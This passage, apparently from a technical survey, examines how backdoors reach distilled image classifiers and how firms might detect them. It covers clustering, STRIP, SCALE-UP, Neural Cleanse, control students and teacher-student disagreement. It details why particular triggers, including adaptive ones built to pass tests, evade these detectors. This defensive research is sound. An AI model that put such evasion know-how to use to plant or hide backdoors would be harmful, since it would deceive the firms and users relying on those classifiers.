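Reclassification can also fail here, because the alteration that misleads the teacher often misleads other networks. A new network trained without the suspect cluster might classify the altered images as "frog" and confirm the false label. Generated pictures that look like Egyptian cats would pass this test too.

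### When the distillation data are clean

If the backdoor comes from the teacher, as in SCAR or BackWeak, the distillation data are clean. Activation clustering will then find nothing, or raise a false alarm, whether or not the student has a backdoor. A negative result therefore makes it less likely, at most, that the data are the source of a backdoor, and is not evidence that the student is clean.

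Clustering the teacher's own training data might have revealed any poisoning by an attacker, but a firm that downloads its teacher rarely has that data.

### Triggers that already occur in clean photographs

The distinction between clean and poisoned data becomes less useful when the trigger is something that ordinary photographs already contain. Liu and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023 with INK, a backdoor whose trigger is high image variance (roughly, strong contrast). Every large collection includes some high-contrast pictures. A teacher with this backdoor assigns them to the target class, and a student distilled on clean data learns to do the same. An attacker can then activate the student's backdoor with any picture by raising its contrast.

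On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 99.7% in the teacher and 99.0–99.8% in students distilled under four conditions. A version of the attack that leaves all training labels correct reached 98.9% in the teacher and 94–99% in the students. Results on German traffic signs were similar, apart from one student at 85%.

In 2026, Lee and colleagues extended the idea to the full ImageNet dataset. Their method, DAR, uses patterns found in a few per cent of ordinary photographs. The spatial version uses the appearance of one small region, and the frequency version uses broad variations in brightness and colour across the picture. The table shows the attack success rates in students distilled on clean data.

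| Teacher | Student | Spatial trigger | Frequency trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 | 96.2% | 96.7% |
| ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 with half the channels | 94.8% | 99.0% |
| ResNet-50 | EfficientNetV2-B0 | 89.9% | 84.6% |
| ResNet-50 | DeiT-Tiny | 88.4% | 96.2% |

The paper's claim that success stays above 96% for both of the first two pairs is slightly too high for one of the four results. In the second pair, lowering the weight on distillation from 0.7 to 0.5 reduced the spatial trigger's success rate from 95% to 53%, while the frequency trigger still worked 95% of the time.

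Lee and colleagues argue that the backdoor passes to the student only if the distillation data contain examples of the rule. With 50 ImageNet classes, including the target class, the success rate was 95% for the spatial trigger and almost 100% for the frequency trigger. Without the target class, both rates were zero. These zeros are weaker evidence than they look, because the spatial pattern is spread fairly evenly over the classes, so removing one class should leave most of the examples in place. A simpler explanation is that the student had no output for the missing class and could not have chosen it, but the paper does not say whether the student had that output.

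These teachers already have an active backdoor that makes them misclassify some ordinary photographs, and a firm can look for those errors. About 5% of ImageNet pictures contain the pattern used by the spatial trigger, and about 3% contain the one used by the frequency trigger. If the ResNet-50 teacher assigned all of those pictures to the target class, its accuracy of 76.7% should fall by about 3.8 percentage points with the spatial trigger and 2.3 with the frequency trigger. The actual falls were 3.6 and 2.1. In a test set of 50,000 pictures with 50 of each class, the teacher would then assign roughly 2,500 or 1,500 pictures to a single class, depending on the trigger.

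Counting the teacher's answers on clean photographs might therefore expose DAR more easily than clustering would. Lee and colleagues do not report such a count, so this is an inference from their figures. The check would be much weaker against INK on CIFAR-10, where the attacker changed the labels of only 1% of the training images. The target class's share of the teacher's answers would rise from 10% to about 10.9%, and ordinary mistakes could easily hide that increase.

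Clustering could also work on these clean data if the firm groups the pictures by their true labels. For example, teapot photographs that the teacher assigns to the target class must have different activations from the other teapots, because the teacher classifies them differently. Grouping by the teacher's answers is less promising, because the misread pictures may have activations similar to those of ordinary members of the target class. Lee's group measured how much ordinary images use the channels (groups of units) that matter most to each backdoor. For the four conventional attacks, these channels ranked no higher than the 22nd percentile. For DAR, they ranked between the 28th and the 79th, so the backdoor uses much the same parts of the network as normal classification.

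Liu and colleagues tested their attack against Neural Cleanse, image transformations and pruning, but not against any clustering method. The Neural Cleanse scores stayed close to those of a clean model. They concede that a defender could filter out training images with extreme values of common statistics, but argue that an attacker can choose a less obvious statistic or combine several, and that a defender who doesn't know which to measure can't screen for it.

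### Clustering the pictures that reach the student

A firm can also apply these methods to the images users submit to the finished student. For SCAR, this is more promising than searching the distillation data, because the trigger appears only at this stage. Chen and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They plotted last-layer features for ordinary and triggered CIFAR-10 test images in a SCAR teacher and in a MobileNet-V2 distilled from it. Both kinds of image formed well-separated clusters in the teacher, but in the student only the ordinary images did, and most of the triggered ones fell in the target class.

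Activation clustering on the images that the student labels "aeroplane" may pick out the triggered ones if their activations form a separate cluster within that class, but not if they mix with those of real aeroplanes. The t-SNE plot cannot establish which is the case, because t-SNE distorts distances when it reduces many dimensions to two. Chen's group did not run activation clustering on the student.

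Activation clustering also struggles when few of the pictures are poisoned. If an attacker adds five triggered pictures to 1,000 genuine aeroplane pictures, the triggered ones make up 0.5% of the group. By the calculation above, k-means would isolate them only if they lay more than 11 standard deviations from the rest.

The spectral signatures method scores each image individually, so it does not need a whole cluster. Lee and colleagues ran a detector of this kind on incoming images, with the threshold set to reject about 5% of clean ones. The table gives the results for ResNet-50 teachers on ImageNet. The last column counts only triggered images that the detector accepted and the model then assigned to the target class.

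| Attack | Clean images rejected | Attack success rate, no detector | Attack success rate, with detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blend | 4.6% | 99.9% | 15.7% |
| Refool | 5.8% | 97.7% | 14.4% |
| BadNets | 4.8% | 99.1% | 83.3% |
| WaNet | 4.2% | 99.98% | 92.3% |
| DAR, spatial | 3.3% | 99.95% | 99.2% |
| DAR, frequency | 3.7% | 100% | 100% |

The detector stopped most of the Blend and Refool images but few from the other attacks. It rejected less than 1% of DAR's triggered images, a smaller share than it rejected of clean images. On ResNet-18 models with the two DAR backdoors, the attacks still succeeded on 93% and 94% of triggered images, though the paper does not identify these models as teachers or students.

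These results do not show how spectral signatures would perform on poisoned distillation data, where the method can compare hundreds of poisoned pictures with the other pictures that have the same label. The detector usually missed even the conspicuous BadNets patch, so part of the failure may come from using the method on incoming images.

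## Testing inputs at run time by perturbing them

Perturbation tests change a submitted picture and check whether the student's prediction changes too, whereas spectral signatures compare the picture's activations with those of other pictures. Blending a photograph of a deer with one of a car, or making it far too bright, will often stop a classifier from labelling it a deer. A trigger is meant to produce the target class whatever else the picture shows, so the prediction for a triggered picture may stay the same. The tests therefore treat an unusually stable prediction as a sign of a trigger.

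These tests need only the student's outputs. They work the same way whether the backdoor came from poisoned data or from the teacher, and whether or not anybody planted it, so a firm can use them without settling the dispute over SCAR. But they can't show that a student is clean before release. The firm has no triggered pictures at that stage, so it can measure how often a test flags clean pictures but not how many triggered ones it would catch.

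### Blending the picture with others

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, proposed a test with four steps:

1. Make N copies of the incoming picture and blend each with a different clean picture, chosen at random.
2. Run the model on every blend and calculate the entropy of its predicted probabilities, which measures how unsure the model is.
3. Average the N entropies.
4. Reject the picture if the average is below a threshold.

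The score of a picture $x$ is

$$H(x) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_{n,i}\,\log_2 y_{n,i}$$

where $M$ is the number of classes and $y_{n,i}$ is the probability that the model gives to class $i$ for the $n$th blend. The entropy of a prediction is 0 bits when the model is certain and $\log_2 M$ bits when it finds all classes equally likely, which is 3.32 bits for ten classes.

The table shows an invented example with three blends. The probabilities are for the three classes, frog, deer and car, in that order, and the trigger's target class is frog.

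| Blended with | Clean deer | Entropy | Deer with trigger | Entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A frog | 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | 1.36 | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.16 |
| A car | 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 | 1.30 | 0.96, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Another deer | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.99, 0.005, 0.005 | 0.09 |
| Average | | 1.08 | | 0.18 |

A threshold of 0.5 bits would reject the triggered deer and accept the clean one.

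The formula averages the model's uncertainty about each blend and ignores whether the blends get the same class, although the idea behind the test suggests measuring that agreement. If a model gave a different class to every blend of a clean picture, but was 98% sure each time, the score would be as low as for a triggered picture. The test works because blends of clean pictures usually leave a model unsure, so it should work less well on a model that stays confident. Gao's group got their worst result on MNIST, where clean digits averaged only about 0.2 bits.

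The firm can set the threshold using only clean pictures and the student it will deploy, so it doesn't need a second student that it knows to be clean. It measures the clean pictures' entropies, assumes they are normally distributed, and picks the value below which 1% of clean pictures should fall. For one CIFAR-10 model, the entropies had a mean of 0.97 bits and a standard deviation of 0.30, and the threshold was 0.28.

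Gao and colleagues tested 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images per model, with 100 blends for each image. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the test missed no triggered images on CIFAR-10 or German traffic signs, and it missed 1.85% on MNIST when the trigger was a small square. In a further CIFAR-10 experiment, most of the triggered images it missed did not activate the backdoor. On a much smaller network with about 70% accuracy, the test missed 0.6% of triggered images at the same false-positive rate, so a student's small size should not be a serious obstacle.

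Even at a false-positive rate of 1%, an app that receives 100,000 photographs a day would reject about 1,000 good ones.

### Multiplying the pixel values

Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SCALE-UP*, brighten the picture and do not blend it. Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). The test multiplies all of them by several factors, for example 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, and cuts off anything above 1. The score is the share of brightened copies that keep the original class:

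$$\mathrm{SPC}(x) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{n \in S} \mathbf{1}\{C(n \cdot x) = C(x)\}$$

Here $S$ is the set of factors, $C$ is the model's predicted class, and the bold 1 equals one when the condition in braces holds and zero otherwise. If the student labels the five copies of a clean deer picture "deer", "deer", "bird", "aeroplane" and "aeroplane", the score is 0.4. If it labels all five copies of a deer picture with the trigger "frog", as it did the original, the score is 1. The test flags any picture whose score exceeds the threshold.

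This method uses only the predicted class, whereas STRIP needs the probabilities. It also checks directly whether the answers agree.

Guo's group found the effect by comparing clean and backdoored models. As the pixel values rose, confidence in the original answer fell for clean images in both. For triggered images, it fell in the clean model but stayed fairly steady in the backdoored one. The group also proved a theorem that predicts this, but it treats the network as a much simpler model and applies when the training data contain nearly as many poisoned images as clean ones. Their experiments are more informative. With only 0.4% of the training data poisoned, the trigger worked less than 70% of the time, but the AUC for detecting the triggered images that fooled the model was still above 95%.

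Clean images of some classes also keep their label when brightened, which causes false alarms. A second version of the test reduces these false alarms by adjusting the score for the predicted class, using about 100 clean images of each class. A plant app would need that many clean images of every species.

Both tests multiply the student's computation. SCALE-UP needs about five extra predictions per picture, and STRIP needed about ten on traffic signs. Guo and colleagues report a slowdown of only about 5%, but they ran all the copies through the model at once, which a phone may not be able to do.

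### What the tests assume about the trigger

Both methods depend on the trigger surviving the perturbation, working on any picture, and outweighing the rest of it. How well these assumptions hold depends on the trigger. Guo and colleagues compared the two methods on conventional backdoors, and the table gives the AUC for each. Ranges cover the two versions of SCALE-UP.

| Trigger | STRIP, CIFAR-10 | SCALE-UP, CIFAR-10 | STRIP, Tiny ImageNet | SCALE-UP, Tiny ImageNet |
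| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small patch (BadNets) | 98.9% | 97.1% | 95.9% | 93.6–94.7% |
| Universal adversarial perturbation | 67.1% | 81.6–83.0% | 63.8% | 76.3% |
| Slight warping (WaNet) | 47.5% | 91.8–92.5% | 50.1% | 94.3–94.6% |
| Pattern that differs for each image (ISSBA) | 49.8% | 94.5% | 47.1% | 94.8–94.9% |

STRIP is no better than guessing against the last two triggers. SCALE-UP does well against most of them, although its inventors ran the comparison.

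None of these models was a distilled student. Neither Ma and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues ran STRIP or SCALE-UP on their student models, so everything below about those students is inferred from other models.

### A white square learned from one class

The students with a clean teacher learned their backdoor from pictures of deer with a small white square. Scaling leaves the square intact, because white pixels are already at the maximum, but it brightens the surroundings. At a factor of 11, every colour value above 0.09 reaches the maximum, so the surroundings may turn white and hide the square. Judging by the high scores for small patches in the table, this does little harm in practice. Blending fades the square, but STRIP caught nearly all images with small opaque triggers.

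STRIP may miss the backdoor if the square works only on deer rather than on any picture. If the student's rule is "a deer with a white square is a frog", blending the deer with a car weakens the features that the rule requires. The student's prediction may then be as uncertain as it would be for a clean picture, and STRIP would accept the deer.

Gao and colleagues tested a backdoor of this kind on CIFAR-10. The trigger succeeded on 98% of images from seven source classes, but on only 20% of ships and 12% of trucks. Entropies still differed between clean and triggered images, but the researchers concede that the test appears ineffective if the defender has no triggered examples to learn from. The test would probably do worse if deer were the only source class, because only one in ten randomly chosen pictures would be a deer, whereas about seven in ten came from a source class in their experiment.

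Ma's group measured success only on triggered deer, so their results don't show which rule the students learned. There is some reason to expect the general one, because Gao and colleagues note that a model tends to apply a trigger to every class unless trained otherwise, and Ma's group describes no triggered training pictures of other animals that kept their correct labels. If the square also makes the students label cars and horses as frogs, both tests should work about as well as they do on an ordinary patch. Testing the students on pictures from the other classes with the square added would settle this.

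### A faint pattern over the whole picture

SCAR's trigger covers the whole image, and both operations alter it. Blending with equal weights halves the trigger's strength. In the simplified version of SCAR, cutting the pattern's strength from 13% to 6% lowered the success rate from over 80% to about a third. If SCAR's pattern behaves similarly, the student may no longer classify most blends as the target class, and the entropy would look normal. This is a rough guess, because blending also weakens the image's own features, which could make it easier for the trigger to change the prediction.

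Scaling pixel values strengthens the pattern in dark areas and erases it in brighter ones. Suppose the pattern adds 0.05 to a pixel. If the pixel's value is 0.2, multiplying by 3 increases the difference to 0.15. If its value is 0.5, both the original and altered values reach the maximum of 1, and the difference disappears. The outcome therefore depends on how much of the picture is dark.

The closest measured result is the table's row for universal adversarial perturbations, since Chen and colleagues compare their trigger to one. With AUCs of 64–67% for STRIP and 76–83% for SCALE-UP, either test would probably give some warning but miss many triggered pictures or reject many good ones. The comparison isn't exact, because those models had trained on images with the trigger and a SCAR student never does.

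Making a trigger faint is not enough to defeat STRIP's blending. STRIP made no errors when a cartoon figure covered the entire image at 70% transparency. With a small trigger at 90% transparency, it missed 0.1% of triggered images at a false-positive rate of 0.5%. These models had learned to recognise the faint trigger so firmly that it still dominated their predictions on the blended images. *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024) reports the opposite result, with STRIP flagging none of 20 images that carried an invisible trigger. That result carries less weight because all 20 images came from one class and the backdoor was part of the network's design, which a firm chooses for itself when it distils a student.

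The first assumption looks doubtful for triggers that already occur in clean photographs. INK's trigger is high contrast, and averaging two unrelated pictures of equal contrast halves the variance that the backdoor responds to, so blending may remove the trigger. Brightening changes the contrast of clean pictures too, so it could create the trigger in some of them.

### Cleaning the picture before the student sees it

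Chen and colleagues tested one run-time defence, *SampDetox* (Yang, Jia and colleagues, 2024), on SCAR students. It uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator. The defence adds noise to the incoming picture to destroy any trigger, then removes the noise and passes the restored picture to the classifier. The table gives the results for MobileNet-V2 students on CIFAR-10.

| Kind of distillation | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success rate before | Attack success rate after |
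| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Response-based | 91.6% | 84.1% | 99.9% | 56.4% |
| Feature-based | 91.0% | 82.3% | 99.9% | 52.6% |
| Relation-based | 91.3% | 83.7% | 99.9% | 76.0% |

The student still misclassified more than half of the triggered pictures, and its errors on ordinary pictures nearly doubled. The two problems are connected because noise strong enough to destroy a trigger also destroys part of the picture's content, as *SampDetox* acknowledges.

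This method mitigates backdoors without detecting them, so a firm that used it would not learn whether its student had a backdoor or which pictures contained a trigger. *Lite-BD* (2026), a later paper, likewise lists it under purification, separately from methods that detect poisoned samples. Yang and colleagues see purification as an advantage because the user still gets an answer, whereas a detector discards the suspicious picture.

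A firm could use the method as a detector by flagging any picture for which the student's answer changes after cleaning. By the figures above, this would be a poor detector, catching about 24–47% of triggered pictures and wrongly flagging at least 7–9% of clean ones. Its logic is the reverse of STRIP's, because here the triggered pictures are the less stable ones. A test that flags stable answers works only if the change disturbs ordinary pictures more than it disturbs the trigger.

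### Attackers who know the test

An attacker who knows about a test can prepare a model to pass it. When Guo and colleagues tried this against SCALE-UP on CIFAR-10, the test's AUC fell from 97% to 46.7%. They give no false-positive rate for this case, but with an AUC so close to 50%, the test is about as likely to flag clean pictures as triggered ones. However, small amounts of random noise greatly reduced the success rate of the backdoor prepared to evade the test, while hardly affecting the ordinary one. A firm could therefore add noise to incoming pictures as a second defence.

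Gao's group found a similar trade-off with STRIP. Their disguised backdoor still succeeded 99.95% of the time, and triggered and clean images had similar entropies, so a threshold set for 1% false alarms would catch few triggered images. But the clean images' entropies were no longer normally distributed, and they were above 3.0 bits, close to the maximum of 3.32, compared with an average of 1.11 for a model with the same trigger and no disguise. A firm can check for these signs before release because it needs only clean images. This is the only case in which a perturbation test could raise suspicion about a student without a triggered image.

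In both experiments, the attacker shaped the training of the model that the detector examined. A firm trains its own student, so the attacker would have to introduce the disguise through the distillation data or the teacher. Neither study tested whether that is possible.

### Why the test has to run on the student

If the teacher answers triggered pictures correctly, running these tests on it won't reveal the trigger, because there is no abnormal answer whose stability they could measure. A firm might otherwise prefer to test the teacher, which is more accurate and doesn't have to fit on a phone.

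The SCAR teacher classifies a picture of a deer carrying SCAR's pattern as a deer, and when the firm blends or brightens the picture, the teacher's answer changes much as it would for any other deer. Even a perfect perturbation test on the teacher would accept the picture, which the student would then classify as an aeroplane. So the failure of SCALE-UP, MDTD and TED on the SCAR teacher doesn't show how they would perform on its students. Testing a clean teacher is equally uninformative about the white square, because that teacher ignores the square.

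A teacher with an active backdoor gives wrong answers to triggered pictures, and those answers may be unusually stable when the pictures are perturbed. The test can still fail, as SCALE-UP did on the BackWeak teacher.

The teacher is more useful earlier, when the firm filters its distillation data, but the warning sign there is the opposite of the one at run time. The stability filter that Ma and colleagues suggest treats an unstable answer from the teacher as suspicious, because the adversarial changes that mislead the teacher are often fragile. At run time, a stable answer from the student is suspicious, because the same backdoor misleads the student through the white square, which is robust. A firm that used the same rule at both stages would keep the poisoned pictures during filtering or accept the triggered ones at run time.

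## Inspecting the student model and comparing it with its teacher

Perturbation tests can detect a backdoor only after somebody submits a triggered picture. To find one before releasing the app, the firm has to examine the student itself, without knowing the trigger or the target class. Unlike a platform that scans a stranger's model, the firm can train more students in the same way for comparison, and it still has the teacher.

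### Reconstructing a trigger with Neural Cleanse

Trigger inversion searches for a pattern that works like a trigger. Bolun Wang and colleagues introduced the best-known method, Neural Cleanse, in 2019. They reasoned that a backdoor creates a shortcut to the target class. Making an ordinary classifier label every picture "frog" should take a large change to each picture, but if the classifier has a backdoor triggered by a small patch, adding the patch is enough.

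For each class $t$, the method looks for a mask $m$ and a pattern $\Delta$. The mask holds one number per pixel. At 0 the pixel stays as it is, at 1 the pattern replaces it, and values in between blend the two. The search minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x'_n),\,t\big)+\beta\,\|m\|_1, \qquad x'_n=(1-m)\odot x_n+m\odot\Delta$$

$x_n$ is one of $N$ clean pictures, $x'_n$ is its altered version, and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The cross-entropy CE is small when the model assigns the altered pictures to class $t$. The size of the mask, $\|m\|_1$, is the sum of its numbers, and β sets how heavily the search penalizes large masks. A solid 3-by-3-pixel patch has a size of 9.

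The method searches once for each class, gets one size from each search, and checks whether any size is far below the rest. For example, if the sizes for a ten-class student were 98, 102, 95, 105, 100, 97, 103, 99, 101 and 20, the 20 would stand out.

1. The median size is 99.5.
2. The distances from the median are 1.5, 2.5, 4.5, 5.5, 0.5, 2.5, 3.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 79.5. Their own median, called the median absolute deviation, is 2.5.
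3. Multiplying this by 1.4826 gives about 3.7. The factor makes the result comparable to a standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve.
4. The anomaly index of the last class is 79.5 divided by 3.7, or about 21.

The method flags a class if its size is below the median and its index is above 2, so the last class is far over the threshold. The class with a size of 95 has an index of 1.2 and passes. The method uses medians because an outlier inflates the standard deviation. With the mean and standard deviation, the last class would lie only 2.8 standard deviations below the mean.

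Chen and colleagues describe an index above 2 as showing a backdoor with 95% confidence. That figure is reasonable for a single class, but the method tests every class. If the sizes in a clean model were independent draws from a bell curve, each class would have a 2.3% chance of falling two standard deviations below the median. About one in five clean models with ten classes would be wrongly flagged, and about nine in ten with 100 classes. Real sizes may not follow a bell curve, but a plant classifier with hundreds of species still needs a stricter threshold than 2.

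### BTI-DBF and classifiers that recognise backdoored models

BTI-DBF, an inversion method from 2024, works with the model's internal features instead of looking for a small pattern. As Chen and colleagues describe it, the method first learns which features matter for classifying clean pictures. It then trains a generator, a network that alters pictures, to leave those features almost unchanged while changing the others as much as possible. Finally, it alters the test pictures and counts how many the model assigns to each class. If more than half fall in one class, the method reports that class as the target.

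BTI-DBF should cope better than Neural Cleanse with patterns that cover the whole picture, because it has no penalty on trigger size. But it assumes that the backdoor uses features that clean pictures don't need. A student trained only on clean pictures may have no such features, which would fit the information-gap explanation of SCAR.

Another approach is to train many clean and many backdoored models, then train another network to classify them using either their weights or their outputs on a fixed set of inputs. Raw weights are hard to use directly because swapping two hidden units, together with their connections, rearranges the weights without changing what the model does. A classifier that uses weights therefore has to work from summaries that ignore the order of the units.

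A firm can produce clean examples by distilling students in its usual way, but it also needs backdoored ones. A classifier trained on students with white-square backdoors may not detect a backdoored student distilled from a SCAR teacher. Realistic examples take a long time to make. Chen's group needed 59 hours on one graphics card to prepare a single SCAR teacher for their 50-class ImageNet subset, so preparing 100 would take about eight months on that card.

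### Triggers that inversion can miss

Neural Cleanse searches for one pattern that works on pictures of every class. The white square that Ma and colleagues used covers 9 of a CIFAR picture's 1,024 pixels. If the square makes the student label any picture "frog", the search could find a mask of about that size. But if the square works only on pictures of deer, the search has to find a pattern that also works on the other classes, and the mask for "frog" may be no smaller than usual.

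Searching each pair of source and target classes separately would address this, but it takes 90 searches for ten classes and 999,000 for a thousand. It also creates more false alarms, because some pairs are easy to confuse in any model. For example, a search on Chihuahuas and Egyptian cats might find a small pattern even in the transformer students that Ma's group distilled on clean data.

A pattern that covers the whole picture may still be small enough for Neural Cleanse to find, because its mask can be faint. The main trigger in *BackWeak* can change each pixel of a CIFAR picture by up to 3% of the full range. Changing every pixel by that much requires a mask value of at least 0.03 everywhere, which gives a mask size of at least 32. The plain five-by-five patch in the same paper has a size of 25. The simplified version of SCAR worked best at a strength of 13%, which requires a size of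 at least 128. The figures of 32 and 128 are lower limits because blending in a pattern changes a mid-grey pixel by at most half the mask's value. The comparison still suggests that Neural Cleanse is more likely to miss a strong pattern of this kind than a faint one.

No single mask and pattern can exactly reproduce a trigger whose effect depends on the picture it is applied to. High contrast, the trigger in INK, is of this kind. So is the frequency trigger of Lee and colleagues, which replaces a picture's broad variations in brightness and colour with fixed ones. Neural Cleanse should work much better on their spatial trigger, which replaces a small region at a fixed place, but this is a guess because they did not report trying trigger inversion.

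Inversion also finds patterns nobody planted. Searching for the smallest pattern that sends pictures to one class is very close to searching for a universal adversarial perturbation. In ImageNet experiments by Lee's group, one such perturbation succeeded on 83% of pictures. Neural Cleanse compares classes with one another, which is meant to account for this, but some classes may be easier to reach than others even in an untampered model.

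### Control students

A better comparison is with other students. The firm trains control students with the same architecture and settings as its own, but from sources it trusts, and runs the same detector on all of them. If the detector finds a mask of size 20 for "frog" in the firm's student and about 100 in every control, the small mask is suspicious. If the controls' masks are also only about 20, the class is easy to reach without a backdoor.

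The controls should differ from the suspect student in whichever component the firm thinks might have introduced a backdoor. To test the teacher, the firm keeps its own photographs and distils the controls from a different, trusted teacher. These controls would be a poor test of the photographs, because a control trained on poisoned photographs may acquire the same backdoor. To test the photographs, the firm has to distil the controls on ones it can trace. The language models that Sumit and colleagues trained without a teacher were controls in much the same sense.

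A firm with a second, trusted teacher can use it to train a control. That teacher may be less accurate or trained on fewer species, but these limits matter less in a control than in the finished app. A firm with no second teacher can train a control on labels alone. Either control may be easier or harder to mislead for reasons unrelated to a backdoor, the first because it may be less accurate and the second because it never went through distillation.

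The nearest published example is in *BackWeak*, which compares students of untampered teachers with students of attacked ones. The table adds two teacher architectures and gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10 for students that matched the teacher's final outputs.

| Teacher's architecture | Student of untampered teacher | Student of attacked teacher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-34 | 3.7% | 97.5% |
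| VGG-16 | 3.4% | 99.3% |
| RegNet-Y | 11.9% | 96.6% |

Two or three controls would reveal a gap this large. The untampered rate is about three times as high with RegNet-Y as with the other two, perhaps because of the architecture or the trigger. A control should therefore ideally come from a teacher with the same architecture as the suspect teacher.

Wang and Zhao knew the trigger, whereas a firm would have only a reconstructed pattern. This pattern will usually work better on the model it was reconstructed from than on any other, because the search fitted it to that model. A pattern with a 95% success rate on the suspect student and 40% on the controls is therefore not yet evidence of a backdoor. The firm should also reconstruct a pattern from each control and test it on the other controls. If the success rates of those patterns drop just as much on other models, the suspect student is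 not unusual.

The firm needs more controls to detect subtler differences. If the suspect student is no different from 19 controls, it will still get the most suspicious score of the twenty about one time in twenty. With 99 controls, the chance falls to one in a hundred. The score has to cover all the classes at once, for example by using each student's most suspicious class. Otherwise, testing many classes raises the chance of a false alarm. Published error margins can't replace the controls. The margins that Ma and colleagues give on CIFAR-10 accompany averages over the last 30 rounds of training, and they don't establish how much separately trained students differ.

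Blurring is another check on a reconstructed pattern, and it takes little compute. In tests with a ResNet-50, Lee and colleagues blurred and compressed images carrying either a universal adversarial perturbation or one of their own triggers.

| Change to the picture | Universal perturbation | Spatial trigger | Frequency trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 82.9% | 99.95% | 100% |
| Slight blur | 25.9% | 99.98% | 100% |
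| Stronger blur | 12.9% | 99.95% | 100% |
| Moderate JPEG compression | 9.3% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Heavy JPEG compression | 0.2% | 99.4% | 100% |

They take this as evidence that their triggers are not adversarial perturbations. A pattern that survives heavy compression would worry a firm more than one that disappears. But the table covers only one perturbation. A stronger perturbation might survive compression, and a backdoor that depends on fine detail might not. Running the same test on SCAR's pattern, with both SCAR students and controls, would be easy and informative, though it could not by itself establish what the pattern is.

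### Detector results on distilled students

Chen and colleagues urge developers to check every student model, but in the first version of their paper they ran all the detectors on teacher models. The detector results in *BackWeak* are also for teachers, and Ma's group did not run any detectors.

Lee's group come closest. Besides ResNet-50 teachers, they tested two ResNet-18 models that contained their backdoors, and other figures in the paper suggest that these two were students. After a repair method called OTBR, the two models had accuracies of 70.0% and 68.3% and attack success rates of 96.4% and 96.2%. Before any repair, the ResNet-18 students in the paper had almost the same accuracies (70.1% and 68.5%) and attack success rates (96.7% and 96.2%). The ResNet-18 teachers were less accurate, at 68.2% and 67.2%, and had attack success rates of about 100%.

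If the models are students, the STRIP results allow a direct comparison. The table's rates without a detector come from the paper's main results.

| Backdoor | Model | Clean images rejected | Attack success rate, no detector | Attack success rate, with STRIP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frequency | ResNet-50 teacher | 6.2% | 100% | 38.4% |
| Frequency | ResNet-18, probably a student | 3.4% | 96.7% | 95.8% |
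| Spatial | ResNet-50 teacher | 6.7% | 99.95% | 83.1% |
| Spatial | ResNet-18, probably a student | 6.8% | 96.2% | 82.5% |

With the frequency trigger, STRIP stopped about 62% of the successful attacks on the teacher but only about 1% on the ResNet-18 student, where it rejected a larger share of clean images than of triggered ones. Judging by the clean images rejected, the threshold was more lenient for the student, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. With the spatial trigger, STRIP gave similar results on the two models. The frequency-trigger results still suggest that a detector's success on a teacher is weak evidence that it will work on the student, even when both have the same backdoor. Spectral signatures stopped few attacks on either ResNet-18 model.

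STRIP and spectral signatures both examine incoming pictures, but the paper also contains indirect evidence about inspecting weights. It comes from CLP, a repair method that uses no data and prunes channels whose weights make them unusually sensitive to changes in the input. On the ResNet-18 models, CLP cut the spatial trigger's success rate to 0% without lowering the student's accuracy, which was 70.1% after the repair. The frequency trigger still worked 97% of the time. The spatial backdoor must therefore depend on channels whose weights stand out, and a detector might find them. But CLP prunes the most sensitive channels in clean models too, so the firm would again need controls to learn how many such channels are normal.

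### Comparing the student with its teacher

Most research on backdoor detection assumes that the defender has one suspect model and nothing to compare it with. A firm that has distilled a student also has its teacher. If the trigger affects only the student, the two models will disagree on triggered pictures. Software engineers call this kind of comparison differential testing. They run two programs that should do the same job and investigate any input on which the results differ.

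Chen and colleagues do not report how often the teacher and student disagree, but we can calculate a minimum from the SCAR figures. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, the teacher assigned 1.50% of triggered pictures to the target class, and one MobileNet-V2 student assigned 99.94%. Even if the student's share included every picture the teacher assigned to that class, the two models would disagree on at least 99.94 − 1.50 = 98.44% of triggered pictures.

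The models' error rates limit how often they can disagree on clean pictures. When two models give different answers, at least one is wrong, so they can't disagree more often than the sum of their error rates. The teacher was wrong on 7.53% of clean pictures and the student on 8.38%, so they disagree on at most 15.9% of them and at least 0.9%, the difference between the two rates. The table gives the same calculation for other students.

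| Dataset and student | Disagreement on triggered pictures | Disagreement on clean pictures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNet-V2, response-based | At least 98.4% | 0.9–15.9% |
| CIFAR-10, EfficientViT, feature-based | At least 75.8% | 4.7–19.8% |
| ImageNet, 50 classes, MobileNet-V2, response-based | At least 79.6% | 0.5–71.9% |
| ImageNet, 50 classes, EfficientViT, feature-based | At least 50.9% | 7.2–78.7% |

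On CIFAR-10 the two ranges are far apart, so disagreement would separate triggered from clean pictures well. On the ImageNet subset, where both models make many mistakes, the limits don't show whether it would work. For clean pictures, a firm can measure the disagreement directly instead of relying on such limits, by running both models on its test photographs before release. The rate of disagreement on these pictures is also the false-alarm rate.

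The test should also detect the backdoor that Ma's group planted through poisoned data, because their clean teacher does not respond to the white square. If that teacher labels no more triggered deer "frog" than the clean students did (3–4%), it must disagree with a student that labels 99% of them "frog" on at least 95% of them. But the students were only about 79% accurate, so a teacher that is 90% accurate would disagree with them on between 11% and 31% of clean pictures, and false alarms would be frequent.

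### What the comparison costs

The simplest way to use disagreement is to run both models on every photograph a user submits. That defeats the purpose of distillation, because the phone can't hold the teacher. The firm could send photographs to a server, but this would cost money, add delay and reduce privacy. It would also have to decide what to tell the user when the models disagree, and if it always gave the teacher's answer, it wouldn't need the student.

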